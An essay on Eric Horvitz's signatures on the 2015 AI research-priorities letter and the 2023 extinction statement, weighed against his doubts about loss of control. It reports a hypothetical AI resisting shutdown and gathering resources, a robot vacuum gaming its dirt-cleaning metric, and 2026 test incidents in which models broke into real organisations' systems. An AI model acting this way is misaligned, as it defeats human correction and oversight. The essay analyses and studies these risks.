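# Eric Horvitz's signatures on the 2015 AI research letter and the 2023 AI extinction statement

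## Who Eric Horvitz is and what he doubted about AI before 2015

Eric Horvitz, an American computer scientist and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed a January 2015 open letter on AI research priorities and a one-sentence public statement from May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Within weeks of each signature, he also said publicly that he did not expect people to lose control of AI, or that he did not much fear it. Whether his doubts contradict his signatures depends on what he doubted and what a signer of each text accepts.

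The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, released the 2015 letter. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and public advocacy on the risks of AI, released the 2023 statement.

Horvitz holds a PhD and an MD from Stanford University. His 1990 dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, is about how a program should act when computing takes time and delay can do harm. For example, a program helping to diagnose a patient in an emergency can sharpen its probabilities by computing longer, but each further second delays treatment. On Horvitz's approach, the program acts once the expected gain from more computing falls below the expected harm from waiting. He also introduced what computer scientists now call anytime algorithms, procedures that have a usable partial answer ready at any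 moment and improve it for as long as they run. In this work he treats how likely something is and how much it would matter as separate questions, and he does so again in his remarks about AI risk.

He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, from 2007 to 2009. According to his Microsoft biography, he directed the company's research laboratories before he became chief scientific officer (in 2020), and he founded and chairs Aether, its internal committee on AI and ethics. He also co-founded the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society groups together. He therefore came to the argument about AI catastrophe as both a leader of the research field and a senior employee of a company that sells AI products.

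### Three ideas that can come apart

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems, so that capability rises very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, as the New York Times reported in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The end product would be a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, whether through loss of control or through misuse, which is people deliberately using AI to cause harm.

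A person can doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion and still believe that people could lose control of AI. A country might hand its power grid and markets to software gradually over forty years, until nobody can switch the software off without wrecking the economy. Someone else might expect an explosion but doubt loss of control, because she thinks each generation of systems will follow instructions as faithfully as the last. A person who is sure that people will keep control can still believe that AI poses an extinction risk, since a perfectly obedient system might help a terrorist group design a pathogen. Loss of control also doesn't have to mean extinction. In 2009, computer scientists gave the New York Times the example of a computer worm that survives every attempt to exterminate it. Such a worm is out of control in the ordinary sense, but it has killed nobody.

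Researchers can also doubt that a rapid intelligence explosion will happen without ruling it out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, includes a question on how soon machines would become vastly better than humans after reaching roughly human level. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. A researcher who gave those answers could fairly call herself sceptical of a rapid explosion, even though she gave it a 10% chance.

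### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Horvitz's first large contribution to this debate was a study of the long-term future of AI, which he commissioned as AAAI president in 2008 and co-chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In its published terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns that people might lose control of "computer-based intelligences", and to consider social, legal and ethical effects as well. The 25 members included the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden, and they split into three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe chaired a second on disruptive advances and nearer-term challenges, and David Waltz chaired a third on ethical and legal questions.

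After several months of email and telephone discussion, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. (The New York Times gives 25 February.) The site was symbolic because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material between organisms. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) noted the limits of the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments and needed answers urgently, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and its own scientists often found the pace disappointing.

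According to the report, the panel felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, about a "coming singularity" (the moment after which machine intelligence would change everything), and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on control suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted to shift attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

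Yet the panel's members also felt that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verification means establishing in advance what a system can and cannot do, for instance proving that an autopilot will never command a dive below a set altitude. Some panelists went further and wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion itself. They thought that defining the term better and distinguishing different kinds of accelerating intelligence would show how likely each kind was and what risks it carried.

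Later critics have tended to cite the panel's doubts and leave out its call for research. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a paper on people who doubt the dangers of superintelligence, cites the panel as an example of such doubt and warns that misplaced scepticism deprives safety work of resources. Its quotation from the interim report stops one sentence before the request for research on verification. The panel doubted the outcome, but it still thought resources should go to making systems predictable.

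The panel was also more worried about misuse than about rebellious machines. The nearer-term subgroup discussed whether criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn about a person over a long period and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such effort at the time, but the group wanted research on defences before evidence of such crimes appeared.

It is unclear how much of this was Horvitz's own opinion, because he co-wrote the report as a summary of the views of 25 people, who did not all agree. When the panel presented its findings in Pasadena in July 2009, Campbell (2009) reported in *Smart machines*, for *New Scientist*, that the members agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000. Most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion in the foreseeable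 future. The most conspicuous dissenter was McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by a computer scientist who had talked to him that summer, he was certain that machines would eventually outthink humans and thought it could happen within a couple of decades. He called the decisive step an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly bootstraps itself into a better version.

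### The missing reasons

The panel recommended explaining why scientists were comfortable, but it never gave the reasons. Horvitz and Selman described their August 2009 text as an interim report. The 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in a Springer volume still included a statement that the final report had not been issued, and AAAI's page on the study has only the chairs' report and briefing slides. A reader wrote to ask McAllester what had happened to the promised rationale. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades, and that he was trying as hard as he could to cause one.

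The criticism seems fair. The interim report records that a group of eminent researchers was sceptical, but readers have to take the scepticism on their authority. The few reasons available come from incidental remarks. Campbell said the panelists knew of no project that could lead to systems capable of improving themselves, and the chairs' comment on the field's slow progress suggests a second reason. Both reasons concern the state of AI in 2009, so they don't show that control would hold if progress sped up. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher whose reply appeared with the 2012 reprint, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing the larger scenarios might prove a historic mistake.

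Selman's account supports this reading. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, he recalled that the panel had thought the subject needed careful study but no urgent action, and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Scepticism based on slow progress should weaken when progress speeds up, and Selman's seems to have done so.

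Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected on different grounds. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) was willing to grant that people might never lose control of machines, but he worried about which people would control them. Machines that obeyed their owners could still put millions out of work or give a dictator a robot army, so reassurance about control addressed much less of the threat than the public might think.

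### Horvitz in his own voice

In July 2009 Horvitz told the New York Times that he had called the panel together because he felt AI scientists would sooner or later have to give some assessment. Technologists with grand visions of machine intelligence were gaining an audience, and so were people who feared it. He treated the visions with some irony, saying "Technologists are replacing religion" and likening their ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of the age. But he also believed that computer scientists had to respond to the ideas of superintelligent machines and AI systems running amok, and he said the panel was looking for ways to steer research away from a technological catastrophe. He did not give the Times an estimate of how likely such a catastrophe was.

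He told *New Scientist* about a much more immediate danger. Campbell reports that, besides malware, Horvitz warned that people were close to creating systems so complex and opaque that they would not understand them. He was not predicting that people would lose control of AI, though failing to understand it could be a step towards that.

Horvitz stated his view from these years most plainly in a later interview with NPR, the American public radio network. He doubted that an automated receptionist of the kind he was then building could ever lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to a kite evolving into a 747 on its own. When asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no and admitted to mixed feelings. He also thought the scientific study of superintelligence would be worth the investment even for people who thought losing control was unlikely,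 because the harm would be so great if it happened.

### The 2014 memo and the case for studying unlikely things

In early 2014 Horvitz proposed that Stanford University run a programme to study the effects of AI for a hundred years, with a new report every five. Stanford accepted in June, and he and his wife paid for it. He is the sole author of the framing memo, Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. It traces the idea to the AAAI panel, which had raised more questions than it could settle in one meeting.

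The memo lists 18 topics, including privacy, law, warfare and criminal uses of AI. The fourteenth is loss of control. Under that heading, Horvitz describes the fear that superintelligences might arise, slowly or suddenly, and threaten humanity. He then asks whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about and what could make them less likely. The 2009 report had included a conclusion for the public. Horvitz may have posed questions in the memo because he had grown less sure, or only because he was writing a research agenda rather than a summary of findings.

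He says the questions deserve an answer because "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." Studies could relieve the anxiety by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by guiding efforts to make them less likely. He also asks whether public anxiety, which some consider premature or mistaken, might slow or shut down AI research that would otherwise do good. So part of his interest in the subject was in protecting the field.

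Someone can think a disaster unlikely and still think it worth studying. Suppose a disaster would do harm *L* and research would lower its probability by *d*. The research is worth funding when *d* × *L* is greater than its cost. Suppose, for example, that the disaster would kill a million people and has a one in a thousand chance of happening this century. Research that removes a tenth of that chance saves a hundred lives on average, even though its funder is 99.9% sure the disaster won't happen in that time. Horvitz made this kind of argument in his answer to NPR.

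The argument requires that loss of control have a probability above zero and that research can change that probability. His other reasons for the research don't depend on either condition. Work on verification makes ordinary software more reliable whether or not a superintelligence ever appears, and a study is useful if it calms a groundless fear. A request for research on loss of control is therefore very weak evidence of how likely the person making it thinks that outcome is.

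In the same memo, Horvitz argued that delays in adopting useful AI, above all in medicine, were already causing deaths. He judged that such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

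## The January 2015 letter and what Horvitz said that month

By January 2015 Horvitz had twice asked for research bearing on loss of control, in the 2009 panel report and the 2014 Stanford memo, without ever calling it likely. The 2015 letter gave him a third occasion to do so. Galef (2015) announced the letter for the Future of Life Institute on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a notice the same day, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which lists Horvitz among more than 70 early signers.

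Horvitz signed the letter about two weeks before he made his best-known sceptical remark public. The institute's own page for the letter now shows 28 October 2015, so a reader who relied on that date would put the signature nine months after the remark and might conclude that he had changed his mind in between.

Horvitz is third on the institute's list of prominent signers, after Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI. *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a letter to the editor at the end of the year and listed ten authors, with Horvitz again third. Those ten are the first ten names on the institute's list, in the same order, so the byline is poor evidence that he drafted the text.

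### What a signer of the letter accepts

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is about 400 words long. Its signers accept that AI research is progressing steadily, that its effects on society will probably grow, and that the benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They also accept that there are "potential pitfalls", a phrase that appears once in the body of the letter, without an example. They recommend more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They add that this research is timely and that people can start on it now.

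These claims include no mention of extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and no probabilities or dates. Horvitz had made most of them before. The letter cites his AAAI panel as a precedent, and the list of signers describes him as the panel's co-chair.

Much of the press coverage gave a different impression. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) found even the letter's darkest passage "not ominous at all" and contrasted it with alarming headlines from CNET and the BBC. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) complained that the media had "grossly distorted" the letter into doomsday scenarios. So by the time Horvitz spoke up in late January, many people had heard that the letter warned that machines might destroy humanity, which its signers had not said.

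### The attached research priorities

The letter refers to an attached document for examples of the research it recommends, and the document goes much further than the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) thank Horvitz for feedback in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the version that *AI Magazine* printed that winter. Much of their article concerns the short term: forecasts of which jobs will disappear, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and ways of making software reliable. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can score best by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again, so a proof that it follows its instructions perfectly would not show that it does what its owner wants.

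"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins its long-term section with the possibility that researchers will build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It doesn't estimate how likely this is, but says few researchers would argue with great confidence that the probability is negligible. It recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It argues, as Horvitz did in his NPR interview, that even an unlikely danger can justify some research, and compares the cost to home insurance.

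Russell and colleagues describe a control problem that the letter does not mention. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task would tend to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. It would also tend to acquire resources, which are useful for almost any task. Neither tendency requires malice or consciousness, and both would make a capable system harder to correct. Russell and colleagues recommend work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people try to shut them down or change their goals.

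The passage on an intelligence explosion comes last and consists mostly of two long quotations, from Horvitz's 2009 report with Selman and his 2014 memo. The first includes the panel's doubts about an explosion and its wish for more research. However, an ellipsis removes the panel's doubts about large-scale loss of control, which makes the panel look somewhat less sceptical than it was.

Horvitz could sign the letter without agreeing with every item in the document, because the letter cites it as a source of "many examples". Even if he accepted the whole long-term section, he would be committed only to the view that very capable AI is not a negligible possibility and that research on controlling it is worth some money.

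### Signers who disagreed about the risk

The other signatories held such different views on AI risk that a signature is weak evidence of what any of them believed. They included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Bill Hibbard and Itamar Arel had both criticised the AAAI panel for complacency, but they signed the same letter as its two chairs. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also signed.

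Suppose that half of all AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe below 1% and half put it higher, and that 60% of the first group and 70% of the second would sign a letter like this one. Learning that someone signed would then raise the chance that they belong to the more worried group from 50% to about 54%. These percentages are invented, but the actual list of signers suggests that the two groups did not differ much in their willingness to sign. A signature is better evidence that the signer thought safety research was respectable and useful, which some researchers at the time did not.

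### The BBC remark

On 26 January, during AAAI's winter meeting in Austin, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) responded to the public figures who had been warning about AI. Two days later, the BBC reported Horvitz's comments in a video marking his receipt of AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize for advances in AI research. After mentioning the long-term worry that some AI systems might escape human control, he said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

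The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* is the source for most later references to the remark, but its headline is stronger than anything the article quotes him saying. Horvitz spoke about losing control. The article does not quote him on whether AI could kill people, and his forecast does not cover misuse. The BBC also contrasted him with Hawking and Musk, citing their warnings from late 2014, but did not mention that all three had just signed the same letter.

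In the next sentence of the report, Horvitz gives something like a reason for his confidence, saying he expected that "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". If this was his reason, his forecast assumed that people would take precautions, which is consistent with signing a letter that called for research into them. That reading fits his other statements, though he may have meant only that he was an optimist and that care would help.

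Horvitz's written reflections on the prize, on Microsoft's website, are more guarded. He says he is optimistic but wants researchers to "remain vigilant" about risks. His examples are privacy and systems that steer cars or control surgical robots, which must behave safely in unforeseen situations and withstand hackers. He presents his essay with Dietterich as a complement to the anxieties that well-known people had been expressing in the press.

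He had a stake in AI. He told the BBC that over a quarter of his research unit's attention and resources went to it, and he expected it to be the next great area of competition among the big technology companies. This is a reason to look at his arguments rather than rely on his standing. He gave few arguments in the video and more in the essay.

### Two versions of one article

In January Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". They asked for more work on three risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, and what they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice, after the tale of a broom that carries out its orders too literally. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 300 mph, running over pedestrians. They classed out-of-control superintelligence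 as the same kind of risk, in which people fail to instruct a machine properly.

The revised article, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), appeared that October in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading magazine for computer scientists. It changes the car's speed to 125 mph and replaces the science-fiction line with the argument that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledge that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility deeply, and that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

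They also warn that disaster could happen without superintelligence. An autonomous system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks", they write, if someone gave it access, without careful oversight or a failsafe, to financial markets, large weapons systems or machines that synthesise biologically active molecules.

They therefore argue that computer scientists should keep studying every route to loss of control, even if they think the risks "very small and far in the future". This is the closest Horvitz came in 2015 to publishing an estimate. The "even if" may be a concession to readers who held that view, but the rest of the article suggests that the authors shared it. They thought near-term problems more important, but still wanted deeper study of whether superintelligence or anything else could lead to "even temporary losses of control", and appropriate safety practices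 if the risk proved significant.

Neither author has explained the revision. They may have become more worried, or they may have wanted a more careful article for a professional magazine after the reaction to the first. The October text fits the 2015 letter better because it asks for both short-term and long-term research.

### The argument from computational complexity

Computational complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. For example, if each extra task in a scheduling problem doubles the work, scheduling *n* tasks takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer that can do 2⁵⁰ steps in an hour can schedule 50 tasks in that time. One a thousand times faster can schedule about 60, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand, and one a million times faster can schedule about 70. In general, a computer *k* times faster can schedule only log₂ *k* more tasks in the same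 time.

Suppose an AI system designs a successor a thousand times faster than itself, and that successor does the same in turn. Each generation is much faster than the last, but the largest problem it can solve grows by only ten tasks. If designing the next generation is also a problem of this kind, the process may slow down or stall, because a design with ten more parts takes a thousand times as much work.

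Dietterich had spelled out much of this in his own essay, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015). He wrote that virtually all interesting reasoning problems, from finding the best strategy in a game to proving theorems, are "NP-hard", a class of problems for which the computation required, as far as anyone knows, grows exponentially in the worst case. Progress comes from finding some simplifying structure that avoids this exponential growth. An intelligence explosion would need a system that ran experiments, kept discovering such structures, used them to build new computing devices and algorithms, and then gave its creations the autonomy and resources to do the same.

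He did not think that complexity ruled this out. Few computer scientists, he wrote, would claim that their research had reached its limits, so researchers might still find useful shortcuts. He saw the main danger in the last step, reproduction with autonomy, and thought people could prevent it by restricting the resources that new systems receive, as engineers do whenever they test a device.

The argument is also weak because complexity results mostly concern exact solutions in the worst case, and useful work rarely requires finding exact solutions or handling the worst case. A delivery company can do very well with a route 1% longer than the best one. Toby Walsh, another signer of the 2015 letter, defended the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He conceded that much of AI consists of finding practical ways round problems that are intractable in the worst case, but replied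 that these methods have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will not be able to solve some problems.

That is probably true, but people face the same limits. Roman Yampolskiy, who had also signed the letter, objected to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that a system can be superintelligent without solving the unsolvable, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He had earlier taken the limits seriously, arguing in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that for some classes of problem any improvement would have to come from more hardware, not from higher intelligence.

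Small advantages can also matter a lot. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, faults the complexity argument for ignoring extra resources, constant factors (one program can be a hundred times faster than another even if their running times grow at the same rate) and the disproportionate rewards of being slightly more intelligent than a rival. In tennis, for example, a player who wins 55% of points, each independently of the others, wins about nine in ten best-of-three matches. Similarly, an AI system only somewhat better than people at planning might beat them in most long contests, even if it couldn't solve the hardest planning problems.

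Complexity is therefore a decent reason to doubt that faster machines alone could make intelligence rise without limit. It is a weak reason to doubt that machines could far surpass people, and a weaker one to doubt that people could lose control of them, because the "significant jumps" that Dietterich and Horvitz allowed for might be enough to cause that.

### The objection that they passed over superintelligence

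The January article drew a sharp response on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about superintelligence. The post, now called *(misleading title removed)*, accused Dietterich and Horvitz of ignoring the idea that superintelligence makes control a different and harder problem. Its author also found their remedies unconvincing. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted AI systems to judge which requests were reasonable and to notice when they had misunderstood something, but in 2015 nobody knew how to build a system that could do either reliably. The author suspected that the two men did not believe superintelligence would ever arrive, and that this unstated belief explained the rest of their position.

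Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who had also signed the 2015 letter, objected in the comments on the post that the excerpt was misleading. It broke off mid-paragraph and left out the two men's call for more research and their demand that nobody put AI in control of dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely. He said he had found the excerpt hard to reconcile with what he knew of them. The post's author restored the missing passages and removed the title, but pointed out that the science-fiction line was a genuine quotation.

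Steinhardt was right about the excerpt, but the restored passages don't answer the objection. They concern people's growing reliance on AI systems, not systems that are cleverer than their supervisors. When an ordinary program is given a badly worded instruction, someone notices and corrects it, but a superintelligent system might anticipate the correction and prevent it. The October article has more on the long term, but it still treats many superintelligence scenarios as variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In the document attached to the letter, Russell and colleagues address the difficulty directly when they discuss systems that avoid being switched off, and they take this danger more seriously than Horvitz did in his own article.

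Horvitz's former co-chair, Selman, had changed his views more than Horvitz had. In his slides on the change of mood since the 2009 panel, Selman wrote that progress seemed to be "accelerating dramatically", whereas Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in October of "slow, yet steady progress" and of surprisingly little towards general intelligence. Selman pointed out that researchers had failed to predict the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, and that many had abandoned neural networks before then. He thought more of them now saw human-level AI approaching, though they did not agree on what to do about it. He favoured building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate module to monitor them. Dietterich and Horvitz recommended similar monitoring, so Selman and Horvitz disagreed more about how fast AI was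 progressing than about how to make it safe.

### How the doubts stand in 2026

AI systems now do some of the work that an intelligence explosion would require. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This does not establish that each gain will lead to a larger one, as an explosion requires. On temporary loss of control, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, after testers told them they had no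 internet access. The models took serious actions that nobody had intended, in runs lasting 10 to 34 hours. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, so the incidents do not show that people had lost the ability to stop the models.

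## The May 2023 statement and what its signers agreed to

In May 2023 Horvitz signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence mainly about extinction, which the letter he signed in 2015 did not mention. The statement lists him under "AI Scientists", as Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The organisers verified signers by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). O'Brien (2023), in *Experts*, an Associated Press story from the day of release, reported that Microsoft's chief technology and science officers had endorsed the statement, so Horvitz was one of the original signers. Roose (2023), in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put their number at more than 350.

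### The sentence, part by part

The statement is 22 words long and reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

Anyone who sincerely signed a statement about mitigating "the risk" of extinction must have believed that the risk was above zero, but not necessarily that it was large.

Calling something a priority is a judgement about how much attention and money it deserves. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that extinction from AI was not urgent. They said that the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres if they really thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. They guessed that most signers believed runaway AI was some way off. That may well be right,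 but a distant danger can still be a priority if the defences take a long time to build, just as a city on a fault line can prioritise strengthening its buildings without expecting an earthquake this year. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, similarly told O'Brien that nobody was attributing such dangers to GPT-4 or ChatGPT and that he wanted to deal with the risks before they materialised.

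"Alongside" could mean that the three risks deserve equal effort, or only that they belong on the same list. The organisers preferred the stronger reading. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release with a claim that the risk from AI was on the scale of nuclear war, and in the release Hendrycks called for the same level of effort. The signers had signed only the sentence itself. Even on the stronger reading, they were comparing priorities, not probabilities. Someone could think another pandemic far more likely than extinction from AI and still give the two equal priority, because most people would survive the pandemic.

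The words "from AI" matter most for Horvitz because his recorded doubts are about loss of control, not misuse. Lazar and colleagues thought the phrase was ambiguous but implied a rogue autonomous system rather than people who use AI maliciously or carelessly. Hendrycks's remarks in the press release partly support this reading. He listed malicious use among the immediate risks, then asked governments to also confront the danger that future AI systems might themselves threaten human existence. But he told O'Brien that he had kept the text to one sentence so that scientists who disagreed about which risks were most likely could all sign. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who had pushed for the statement, said he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk", although he thought extinction caused by out-of-control systems was historically the most controversial kind. Someone worried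 only about misuse could therefore sign in good faith.

### Why the organisers kept it short

The signers did not have to agree on a probability, a date, a mechanism or a policy. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Hendrycks also thought "people might object to small details" in a longer text. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail also appealed to company heads such as OpenAI's Altman, because they could make their technology sound powerful without accepting any limit on what they did with it.

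In a short preface, the Center for AI Safety said that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. It was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took some of these risks seriously, so that everybody would know this and know that everybody else did too. A researcher may keep quiet about a worry for fear of looking foolish, even if half of their colleagues share it. They have much less reason for that fear once they have all signed the same statement.

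Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, because they had voiced their concerns only in private. This description fits Horvitz badly, since he had discussed loss of control in public since 2009 and had mostly expressed doubt. But his signature added to the common knowledge that the preface describes, and he could expect readers to count him among the people who took severe risks seriously.

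### What was new since 2015

The table sets the statement beside the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter.

| | 2015 letter | 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "potential pitfalls", with no example | human extinction |
| Benefits of AI | huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty | no mention |
| Rank among the world's problems | none | alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| Remedy | more research on robust and beneficial AI | reduce the risk, by no particular method |
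| Probability or date | none | none |

The statement's two main claims are that AI carries some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk should be one of the world's priorities. These claims go beyond anything Horvitz had written up to 2015.

A person could agree with either document and reject the other, so the 2023 statement is not simply a stronger version of the 2015 letter. For example, someone who thought safety research hopeless and wanted to ban advanced AI could sign the statement but not the letter, while someone who wanted more reliable software but regarded extinction as a fantasy could sign only the letter.

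### How an unlikely disaster can be a priority

A signer who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely can still call it a priority, by the same reasoning Horvitz gave NPR for studying an unlikely danger. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% (an illustrative figure, not Horvitz's), the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people alive would be 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million. A pandemic with a 10% chance of killing 80 million people has the same expected number of deaths, so by this measure the signer has reason to rank the two together.

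Many AI researchers would consider 0.1% too low. In a 2023 survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Estimates of extinction alone tend to be lower. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions. Those figures correspond to 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths.

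The tournament figures come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay whose main argument is that such numbers are guesses. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has comparable records for AI, or a theory that could replace them. A good record on other forecasts doesn't help much either, because a habit of exaggerating rare dangers is almost impossible to detect. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, on one common scoring rule, that the other was better.

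If the 0.1% probability is a guess, so is the estimate of 8 million deaths. At a probability of one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would be eight. This is a serious objection to using the calculation to justify a particular, burdensome policy, such as the essay's example of restricting the open release of AI models. The objection has less force against the 2023 statement, whose signers asked for no particular policy. It still has some, because money and attention spent on preventing extinction can't go to fighting malaria, and a guess is a poor reason to move them.

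Other people hold that a small enough probability should count as zero. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates the appeal of this view with a simple case. One charity will certainly save one life, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average, but a donor who chooses it will probably save nobody. The choice looks more foolish as the odds shrink and the prizes grow. But ignoring small chances also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. It requires people to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous, or it lets them pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without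 A being better than C.

A one in a thousand chance is not tiny in this sense, since no airline would fly an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Signers can therefore use the argument from expected deaths if they think extinction is unlikely, but not if they think it is practically impossible.

Many experts seem to combine doubt with concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, of whom 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both. However, only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and being concerned about a risk is a weaker commitment than ranking it with nuclear war.

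### A signer who did not believe in the risk

Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security writer, signed the statement and disowned part of it two days after its release. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to mean that AI was about as serious a risk as pandemics and nuclear war, one worth taking seriously but not panicking over. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and should learn not to sign group statements.

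Schneier's case shows that signing even a one-sentence statement is not conclusive evidence of believing it. But he treated his signature as a mistake and felt he owed his readers an explanation. He did not argue that a person could sign the statement and deny the risk without contradiction, so his example is a poor defence for anyone else who signed while thinking extinction impossible.

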